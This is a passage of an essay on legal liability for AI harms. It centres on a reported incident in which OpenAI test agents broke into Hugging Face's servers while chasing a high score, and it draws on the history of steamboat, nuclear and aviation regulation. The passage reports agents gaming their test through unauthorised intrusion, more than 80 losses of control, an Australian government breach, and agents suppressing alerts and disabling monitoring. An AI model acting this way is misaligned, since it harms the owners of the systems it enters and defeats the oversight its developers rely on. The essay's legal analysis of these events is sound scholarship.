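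Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked the company for complete traces of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) summarises a CNN interview in which Delangue called the attack a crime and said existing legal mechanisms should hold companies responsible for such mistakes. He added that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long court cases against the largest AI developers. Hugging Face was still not a party to any suit at the end of September, and news reports on California's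 suit in mid-November mention no case brought by Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Whether a human directed an action is important in several areas of law.

### Statutes that require intent

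The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Weil points out that its drafters were thinking of human intentions. A prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the agents to break in, and no one has publicly identified such a person.

Liability under California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, depends on whether the defendant acted knowingly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

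Someone is wilfully blind if she strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. An engineer who had heard that agents were escaping from tests and told her colleagues not to check might qualify, but one who never thought of checking would only have been careless. LASST points out that OpenAI chose to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve in the intended way. But a developer can know that an agent is able to hack without knowing that it will hack another company. LASST would probably need internal messages to prove that OpenAI knew this would happen or was wilfully blind to it.

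The order LASST wants has the same weakness. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing such access. If OpenAI again learned of an attack only from the victim, it could argue that it had not broken the order.

### An employer's liability for its staff

If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable, but Weil points out that the doctrine does not yet cover AI agents.

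Ayres and Balkin would extend the doctrine to AI, and Weil shows how far that would go. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while removing him too roughly, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The agents at Hugging Face resemble the rough bouncer, since they used unlawful means to pursue the high score that OpenAI wanted. An agent pursuing a goal it had picked up in training, which its developer never intended, would resemble the bouncer who attacks his rival.

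Victims would therefore have the least protection against the systems that strayed furthest from their instructions. A developer might even have reason to argue that its model strayed further from its instructions than the victim claimed. Vicarious liability would cover the Hugging Face attack if courts extended it, but it is a poor basis for a general rule about autonomous systems.

### Proving negligence

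To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused its losses. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the models' safeguards, but he doubts it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of testing a less restricted model. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct by its models, trained them to follow those rules and isolated the test from the internet. A court would have to decide what more a careful developer would have done, although developers cannot currently verify whether a model has the goals they intended.

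Weil wrote this within days of OpenAI's announcement, and later disclosures make negligence easier to argue. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They still matter because the legal test is whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, and a very small risk on each test can become a near certainty over many tests.

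Suppose 80 losses of control happened in one million test runs. The chance on any single run would be:

80 / 1,000,000 = 0.00008

If the company then carried out 100,000 more runs under the same conditions, the chance of at least one loss of control would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00008)^100,000 = about 0.9997

The number of runs is invented, but as with Matthias's lifts, the company could know that some run would go wrong without knowing which.

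Timing makes California's case harder, because OpenAI discovered many of the earlier cases only when it reviewed its records after July. For example, one of its agents entered an Australian government website in June, but the company found out in August. OpenAI could say that it did not know about these cases when it ran the July test. The attorney general could answer that a careful company would have been monitoring its agents. Negligence covers what a defendant should have known, so poor monitoring could count against OpenAI here, though it might help the company under a statute that requires knowledge.

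Monitoring is also easier for a court to judge than a model's goals. Companies have watched their networks for unusual traffic for decades, and a security expert could testify about normal practice without knowing how the models work. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, but American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. A claimant could still find other evidence that such monitoring was possible in July.

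A court may never decide whether the law reaches a developer that intended no harm. LASST and California chose other legal grounds, and Hugging Face, which has the most straightforward negligence claim, has not brought one. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's ten-count suit includes negligence and strict liability, but Florida filed it in June, before the attack, and it concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users.

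### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce another statute, as LASST does with the anti-hacking law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, though, and LASST was not hacked. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST claims to have diverted resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, as long as that cost was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

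LASST does not seek damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If a judge dismissed it because LASST had not suffered the kind of loss required to sue, the court would not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

California's attorney general, however, can sue without having lost anything, and Rob Bonta did so on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes his suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents into other people's systems without permission. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

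The claim about misleading statements does not depend on what the agents or their makers intended. A court only has to compare what OpenAI told people with what it did. But the claim does depend on the company having made promises, so a developer that tested equally dangerous agents and said nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

California wants a court order, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two OpenAI entities, with room to add up to 100 others. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both entities, they would owe:

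80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every user whom the company had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalties would be:

1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion

The court order could matter more than either figure. Bonta wants OpenAI to make its testing and development safe, so a judge might have to specify what that requires.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. By mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law.

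The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) reports that the agency plans to formally demand information and testimony from executives, and that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

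### Public nuisance

California also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to remove a danger before anyone else was hurt. This would partly answer Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection that liability does not apply to risky conduct until it has caused provable harm.

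Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a nuisance. The paint case helps Bonta, but it also suggests he may have to prove what OpenAI knew.

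Others want courts to restrict development itself. On 28 September Florida asked, in its existing suit, for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face and Australian incidents. On 12 November a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers to freeze work on advanced AI that could escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). Both requests resemble the view that some systems are too autonomous to use, but the plaintiffs want judges to impose the limit under general law.

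### Liability for keepers of wild animals

Weil would avoid the problem of proving fault by making developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. American law already does this for blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, which are dangerous even when done carefully. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and injures a visitor, its keeper has to pay. Weil thinks the Hugging Face attack belongs in the same category because OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless and still failed. A developer that had to pay whether or not it was at fault would have a reason to find the cheapest way of reducing the risk, and a court would not have to work out what that was.

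The rule would cover only harm caused by the danger that makes the activity hazardous. It would cover a break-in by an escaped agent, but probably not a chatbot's mistake about a bereavement fare.

Weil admits that liability stops deterring a company when the harm is more than it could ever pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

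expected damage = $1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million

most it can expect to pay = $100 billion × 0.0001 = $10 million

A developer that considered only its own finances would spend no more than $10 million to remove a risk that costs other people $100 million on average. The attack came from a test, and most AI rules apply only once a product is released, so Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance from the time they start using a model internally, or even earlier.

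Some risks are too large to insure, or would hit too many policyholders at once. For these, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller incident reaches them, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took. In the example, suppose insurance does not help and $90 million of expected damage remains. If one such test in 100 led to a small incident that reached a court, each award would have to be:

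$90 million / 0.01 = $9 billion

A court would have to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen and the chance of the small incident that did. It would also face legal limits. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a claimant would again have to prove serious fault. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million to clean up, a $9 billion award would be 1,800 times that.

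Lawyers who think current law is sufficient see less need for a new category. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, says that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, he rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and argues that responsibility can lie with developers or users. The comparison suits Air Canada's chatbot better than the agents at Hugging Face, which did something nobody had told them to do. Ferguson and Weil both want people to answer for AI systems, but they differ over whether a claimant must show that someone behaved badly or only that a system caused harm.

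Weil has the better argument about compensation. Hugging Face did nothing wrong, and the test benefited OpenAI. It is hard to see why Hugging Face should bear the cost just because no one can say what a reasonable test looks like. Strict liability would do less to produce an explanation of what happened, since OpenAI could have paid for the clean-up in July and kept the agents' traces to itself.

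### Statutes that address autonomous harm

California has not made AI developers strictly liable. AB 316, a state law, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm, but they can still raise other defences, including that they could not have foreseen the harm, that their conduct did not cause it or that someone else was partly at fault.

A plaintiff suing OpenAI therefore still has to prove everything the claim requires, including knowledge if the statute requires it. In practice, it could be hard to distinguish a forbidden defence from legitimate evidence. "No human directed this" is forbidden if it means that only the agents are responsible, but it could also be evidence that no employee knew about the break-in.

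Bills in New York and Rhode Island would go further. As Weil describes them, they would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. This rule would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent.

The attack on Hugging Face would be an easy case under these bills. A human who broke into the servers would have committed a wrong. OpenAI was both user and developer, so it would be liable as the user if it had run the test negligently, and as the developer if it had been careful. Other harms would be more difficult, because a human doctor who misses a tumour has not always done something wrong. In those cases, a court would still have to decide what reasonable care means.

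### Evidence that the developer holds

Strict liability would reduce what a victim has to prove, but she would still need to connect the harm to a particular system. OpenAI had the traces that Hugging Face asked for. In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from each other, though OpenAI would first try to have the case dismissed. California could already demand documents while it was investigating, but according to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded to a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

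The traces may also be incomplete. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This counts against the idea that more capable systems will be easier to hold to account because they leave better records, since an agent that can switch off monitoring may leave a worse record than a simpler program would.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses access to evidence. It applies to products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose an AI assistant destroys a family's photographs. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court can also presume that the assistant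 was defective, or that the defect caused the loss, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property and data that people use for their work. It also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and one of the models was still unreleased. The law that deals best with missing evidence therefore leaves out much of the harm that a developer's own tests can cause.

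The proposed AI Liability Directive, which concerned claims based on fault, would have covered more victims, including companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what a system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Recognising a gap in the law therefore does not guarantee that legislators will fill it.

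### An apology in Sydney

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company found out in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI.

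Kwon apologised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly. Kwon replied that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which he admitted was not good enough. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and would support mandatory disclosure. It had recently warned the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

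The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability, but the consequences were mild, mainly public embarrassment and the possibility of new laws. The committee imposed no penalty, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Yet the hearing produced an account of the delay and a commitment to do better, while California says its subpoena produced mostly material that was already public.

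The two cases differ in many ways, and a company can choose which facts to volunteer at a hearing. But lawyers often advise defendants to say little when each admission could cost money. A government that relies mainly on lawsuits may therefore get compensation but a worse explanation of what happened. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem because the company would have to report without waiting to see whether anyone sued.

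### What a ruling could show

A successful negligence claim by Hugging Face would be the strongest evidence that existing law is enough, because it would show that a court can decide what careful testing involves without a special statute. It would be weaker evidence for cases in which the developer hides or has no money.

If California won only because OpenAI had misled the public, the ruling would hold the company liable for its statements about testing but not necessarily for the testing itself. A win on public nuisance would matter more, because it would hold a developer liable for the danger it created. If the courts instead rejected the claims because no employee knew what the agents were doing, the responsibility gap would clearly exist in law as well, and the case for rules like those proposed in New York and Rhode Island would be much stronger.

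The facts count against the idea that some systems are too autonomous for any accountability scheme. One company was both developer and deployer, and it came forward. Although no one there may have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, people at the company chose to run the test without the usual filters and chose how closely to monitor it. A forum can ask them to justify those choices without treating the agents' behaviour as their own.

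California sued just four months after the attack, which gives some support to the prediction that institutions will produce accountability as capability grows. But this was the most notorious incident of its kind, and OpenAI had admitted to it. Reuters reports that AI companies have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

The cases could also end in settlements. OpenAI might pay a penalty and accept outside audits, which could make its testing safer. But a settlement would leave no ruling on what the law required in July 2026, so the next victim of an escaped agent would have to argue the same legal questions again.

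## What steam boilers, nuclear plants and aircraft show

No court has yet decided who must answer for the Hugging Face break-in, but the law has dealt with other dangerous machines for much longer. Americans used steamboats for 31 years before Congress passed a safety law, and for 45 years before it passed one that worked. Aircraft flew for 23 years before federal regulation began. Nuclear power had a liability scheme before the country's first full-scale plant produced electricity. Steamboats offer the closest comparison between liability and design because Congress relied mainly on liability first and then changed its approach.

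### Three decades of exploding steamboats

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later, a panel set up by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers and giving each steamboat two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice, but Congress made both measures compulsory 35 years later.

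Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed, but the laws had little effect on boats that crossed state lines. A federal court later refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat going from New Orleans to Pittsburgh, because it passed through the waters of ten states.

Nobody fully understood why boilers exploded. Some engineers believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive gas. In 1830 the federal government agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 for experiments. Its researchers watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the gas theory and showed that pressure could burst a boiler whether it rose slowly or suddenly. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

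Congress finally acted after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. Steamboat travel was already becoming safer per mile, but traffic was growing so fast that deaths kept rising. As with AI incidents, a few spectacular cases attracted more attention than the underlying rate.

### Liability and five-dollar inspections

Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, describes the act of 1838 as relying heavily on liability. If a boiler burst, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence, so the owner had to prove otherwise. A captain, engineer or pilot whose carelessness killed someone could be prosecuted for manslaughter. An owner without a valid certificate owed $500, which a court could collect by proceeding against the boat. Anyone who reported a violation could claim half the penalty.

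The act also required boiler inspections every six months. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and owners paid them $5 for certifying that a boat's boilers were fit for use. The law did not define a sound boiler. Owners could choose among inspectors in many ports, so an overly strict inspector would lose business.

In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents reported that prosecutors had brought only 18 cases in ten years. Eight ended in acquittal or dismissal and one was unresolved. Nine people were convicted, but six of them had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries did not want to convict a man of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness.

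Few victims sued either. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits and partly to many owners being too poor to pay damages. Insurers might have covered the damages and demanded better boilers in return, but by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from explosions. The presumption of negligence may even have made matters worse, since the commissioner's informants said it drove responsible owners out of the business.

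The act's failure is strong evidence that making negligence easier to prove achieves little when defendants have no money or insurance. The European Union's new presumptions about defective products could fail in the same way against a small AI company. But the act was not a fair test of the strongest form of liability. In some states, the relatives of a dead passenger may have had no right to sue. The commissioner wanted to give all of them that right and to make shareholders pay when a steamboat company could not, but Congress adopted neither measure in 1852.

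### Pressure tests and licensed engineers

Congress passed the second act after another series of disasters. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in eight months. That count may be too high, since the figures Langlois and colleagues use imply 238 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

The new act told builders what kind of iron to use and how thick it had to be. It set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly test at one and a half times the working pressure. For a boiler working at the maximum, inspectors therefore pumped in water until the pressure reached:

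110 × 1.5 = 165 pounds per square inch

Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of exploding.

The government now paid the inspectors, and a board of nine supervising inspectors could make new rules. Local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could take their licences away. In early 1853, for example, inspectors in Cincinnati investigated a collision in fog between the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh*. The crews had tried to avoid the collision, but the pilots had broken a new rule that required them to sound their bells and whistles every two minutes. The inspectors suspended the pilots' licences, but only briefly because the rule was new. The pilots had to explain themselves to people who understood steamboats, and the penalty was mild enough that the inspectors were willing to use it.

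In its first annual report, the board said that the rate of explosions had fallen by 80% and deaths by 75%, but it declined to say whether the law alone was responsible.

### How much of the improvement came from the law

The best-known version of this story is the historian John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. In his account, unregulated steamboats killed people until the public and the scientists overcame resistance to federal control. Langlois and colleagues dispute this, using better estimates of the number of explosions and the distance people travelled. The totals below come from multiplying their yearly rates by their distance estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

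| Western rivers | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852, under the first act | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile had been falling since the 1820s. The first act made no measurable difference to that trend, but the second did. Langlois and colleagues estimated how often boilers would have exploded in each year from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued. Their estimates add up to about 131 explosions, compared with the actual 47.

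Other things changed at about the same time. A new pump kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was stopped, when most explosions happened. Better gauges and stronger boiler ends also came into use. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the patent commissioner's report, which contained long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. More boats had a single owner, who had a stronger reason to supervise the crew than one of five partners would.

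Some of these improvements would have spread without a law, and the estimates suggest that the act made less difference as they did. In 1853 there were 5 explosions, compared with 22 expected without the act. In 1860 there were 6, compared with 10 expected. The act may have done much of its good by making every owner quickly adopt what careful owners were already adopting. That still saved many lives, but it depended on engineers having learned by then what made a good boiler.

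Congress had tried to regulate details before it knew enough about them. The 1838 act made crews open the safety valve at every stop, which may have caused some explosions. It also required iron rods or chains to connect the rudder to the wheel, but they made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Even the second act caused similar trouble. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) studies the failure of a controversial safety device that the Treasury introduced under that act.

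Congress also did not give the inspectors the help they needed. In 1853 they asked it to require lights on all vessels and to bring tugs, ferries and freight boats under the new rules. In 1860 they were still complaining that it had acted on none of their proposals. Scientific American reported that collisions killed 308 people on steamboats that year, 300 of them on the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. Inspection could also do little if nobody stopped an overloaded boat from leaving. In 1865 the *Sultana*, built for 376 passengers, exploded with a huge crowd of released prisoners of war on board. Estimates of the dead range from under 1,200 to more than 1,800.

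### Boiler inspection by an insurer

The 1852 act did not cover boilers in factories. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* says that American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s and that factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. A group of men in Hartford, Connecticut, thought insurance could change this. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. The company would lose money if its inspectors missed a crack, so it had a much better reason to be thorough than an inspector paid $5 per certificate.

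Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) quotes a report from an insurer of this kind with 2,500 boilers in its care. When one ruptured slightly in Providence, an inspector went there at once and the insurer paid for the repairs.

The Hartford case is good evidence for people who expect markets to produce accountability. No statute required Hartford to inspect anything, and factory owners paid for inspections because they wanted the insurance. The case also shows that insurers may return to a risk they have abandoned once they can examine it, which is relevant to the insurers now excluding AI from their policies.

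But Hartford's inspectors could visit only the factories that hired them. By the company's count, boilers still exploded about once a day in 1897. There were far more boilers by then, so the risk from each one may well have fallen, but voluntary inspection had clearly left many dangerous boilers in use. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted detailed boiler rules two years later, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a national code that many states made law.

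Britain also relied on private inspection for factory boilers. A Manchester association of engineers and mill owners began offering inspections in 1855, yet nearly 500 explosions killed more than 700 people during the 1860s. *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a witness who told Parliament in 1870 that he found it hard to understand why factory boilers had no compulsory inspection.

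### A nuclear liability law before the first accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the Shippingport nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began supplying electricity. The nuclear industry had pressed for the law because companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. Industry money later replaced the government's share.

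A large plant must now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, spread over several years. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the most that victims can collect is:

$500 million + (95 × $166 million) = about $16.3 billion

The industry owes nothing above that limit, though the act commits Congress to consider further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

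A nuclear plant operator's insurance covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve, so victims can be paid before anyone works out which company made the mistake. After a serious enough accident, the operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. The regulator decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not serious enough for this rule to apply, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

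Critics say the cap gives operators too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident causing $200 billion of damage, and equipment costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The reduction is 0.00005, so the expected savings each year are:

for everyone: $200 billion × 0.00005 = $10 million

for the industry and its insurers: $16.3 billion × 0.00005 = $815,000

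The equipment is clearly worth buying, but it would cost the industry more than it saved in damages. The owner would also lose its plant in an accident. If the plant were worth $5 billion, including this loss would add only $250,000 to the expected savings.

Defenders of the cap reply that a bankrupt company pays nothing. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, when it upheld the act. Japan's experience supports it, because the state had to finance much of the compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster even though Japanese law put no limit on the plant operator's liability. No operator could have paid $200 billion, so the cap may change incentives less than the example suggests.

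Weil, who wants AI developers to be strictly liable, would deal with uninsurable risks by adding punitive damages to smaller cases. The Price-Anderson Act leaves those risks with victims and taxpayers. It makes payment more certain for accidents below its liability limit and relies on regulators to prevent larger ones.

### Inspectors who answer to the industry

Those regulators and the power companies both failed at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the warning had not reached the operators. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants.

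INPO's teams include staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The teams grade each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account. Every company has an interest in the safety of the others' plants, since it may have to pay for their accidents and one more meltdown could turn the public against all of them.

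INPO keeps its detailed reports secret. This encourages plants to admit problems, but people who live nearby cannot use the reports to question anyone. Secrecy can also weaken INPO's influence. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. Senior managers left only after the shutdown, when INPO pressed the company's directors to act.

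### Why air accident investigators do not assign blame

The United States began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Manufacturers and airlines wanted licensing because they doubted that the public would fly without it. This supports the prediction that markets produce accountability, although the companies sought it through regulation.

Under current international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators look for causes and leave blame and compensation to the courts. A mechanic who might go to prison has a good reason to say nothing about a bolt he forgot to tighten, and the next mechanic may then make the same mistake. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Because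 the agencies are separate, the NTSB can also criticise the FAA's rules.

American law bars claimants from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in a suit for damages. They can use much of the factual record, but they have to prove fault with their own experts. The board cannot punish anyone or order changes. It makes recommendations, and the government must say in writing within 90 days whether it will follow them.

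In Bovens's terms, air accident investigators obtain the explanation and other forums impose the consequences. OpenAI faced a similar tension between explaining itself and facing consequences last autumn, when it spoke fairly openly to an Australian parliamentary committee but, according to California, answered a subpoena with mostly public material. Aviation handles this tension better because investigators can use legal powers and don't need the airline's goodwill. They also have flight recorders, which airlines are legally required to install before anything goes wrong.

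### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation probably had the best accountability system of any industry, and that system still failed badly with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157 more.

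The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The agency does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, but Boeing pays them and can affect their careers. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar conflict of interest.

Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development and allowed it to operate at low speeds. Key FAA officials did not know about these changes when they decided what pilots needed to learn, so they based their decision on a milder version of the software than the one that went into service.

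Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months. Investigators in several countries explained in detail what had gone wrong. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about software like MCAS.

Blame proved much harder to assign. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for fraud. Most of the money went to airlines, $500 million went to the families of the dead, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. Prosecutors then made a new deal worth about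 $1.1 billion that required no guilty plea. The judge criticised it for failing to secure accountability but concluded that he could not stop it. He dismissed the charge in November 2025, which left Boeing with no criminal conviction over the crashes. The families turned to a federal appeals court.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's engineers and managers. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with more than $60 million in shares and pension benefits, and later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors.

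Boeing accepted that it had to compensate the families of the Ethiopian Airlines passengers, and it settled most of their cases. The families received money and a good explanation of the crashes, but very little happened to the people who made the decisions. A well-designed system had produced some parts of accountability and not others. Designers of a similar system for AI would have to decide which parts matter most, since protecting witnesses and punishing culprits can conflict.

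### What carries over to AI

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compares early steam power with the use of computers to control dangerous equipment. Leveson was writing about ordinary software, but the comparison fits AI in at least one way. Steamboat owners used boilers for decades before anyone could explain why they exploded, and companies now use AI models whose behaviour their own engineers often cannot explain.

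The 1852 act worked partly because inspectors had a simple test. A boiler that holds at 165 pounds of pressure will normally be safe at 110. Nobody has found a similar measure for AI. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous mistake. Statisticians would conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate of such mistakes is no higher than about:

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

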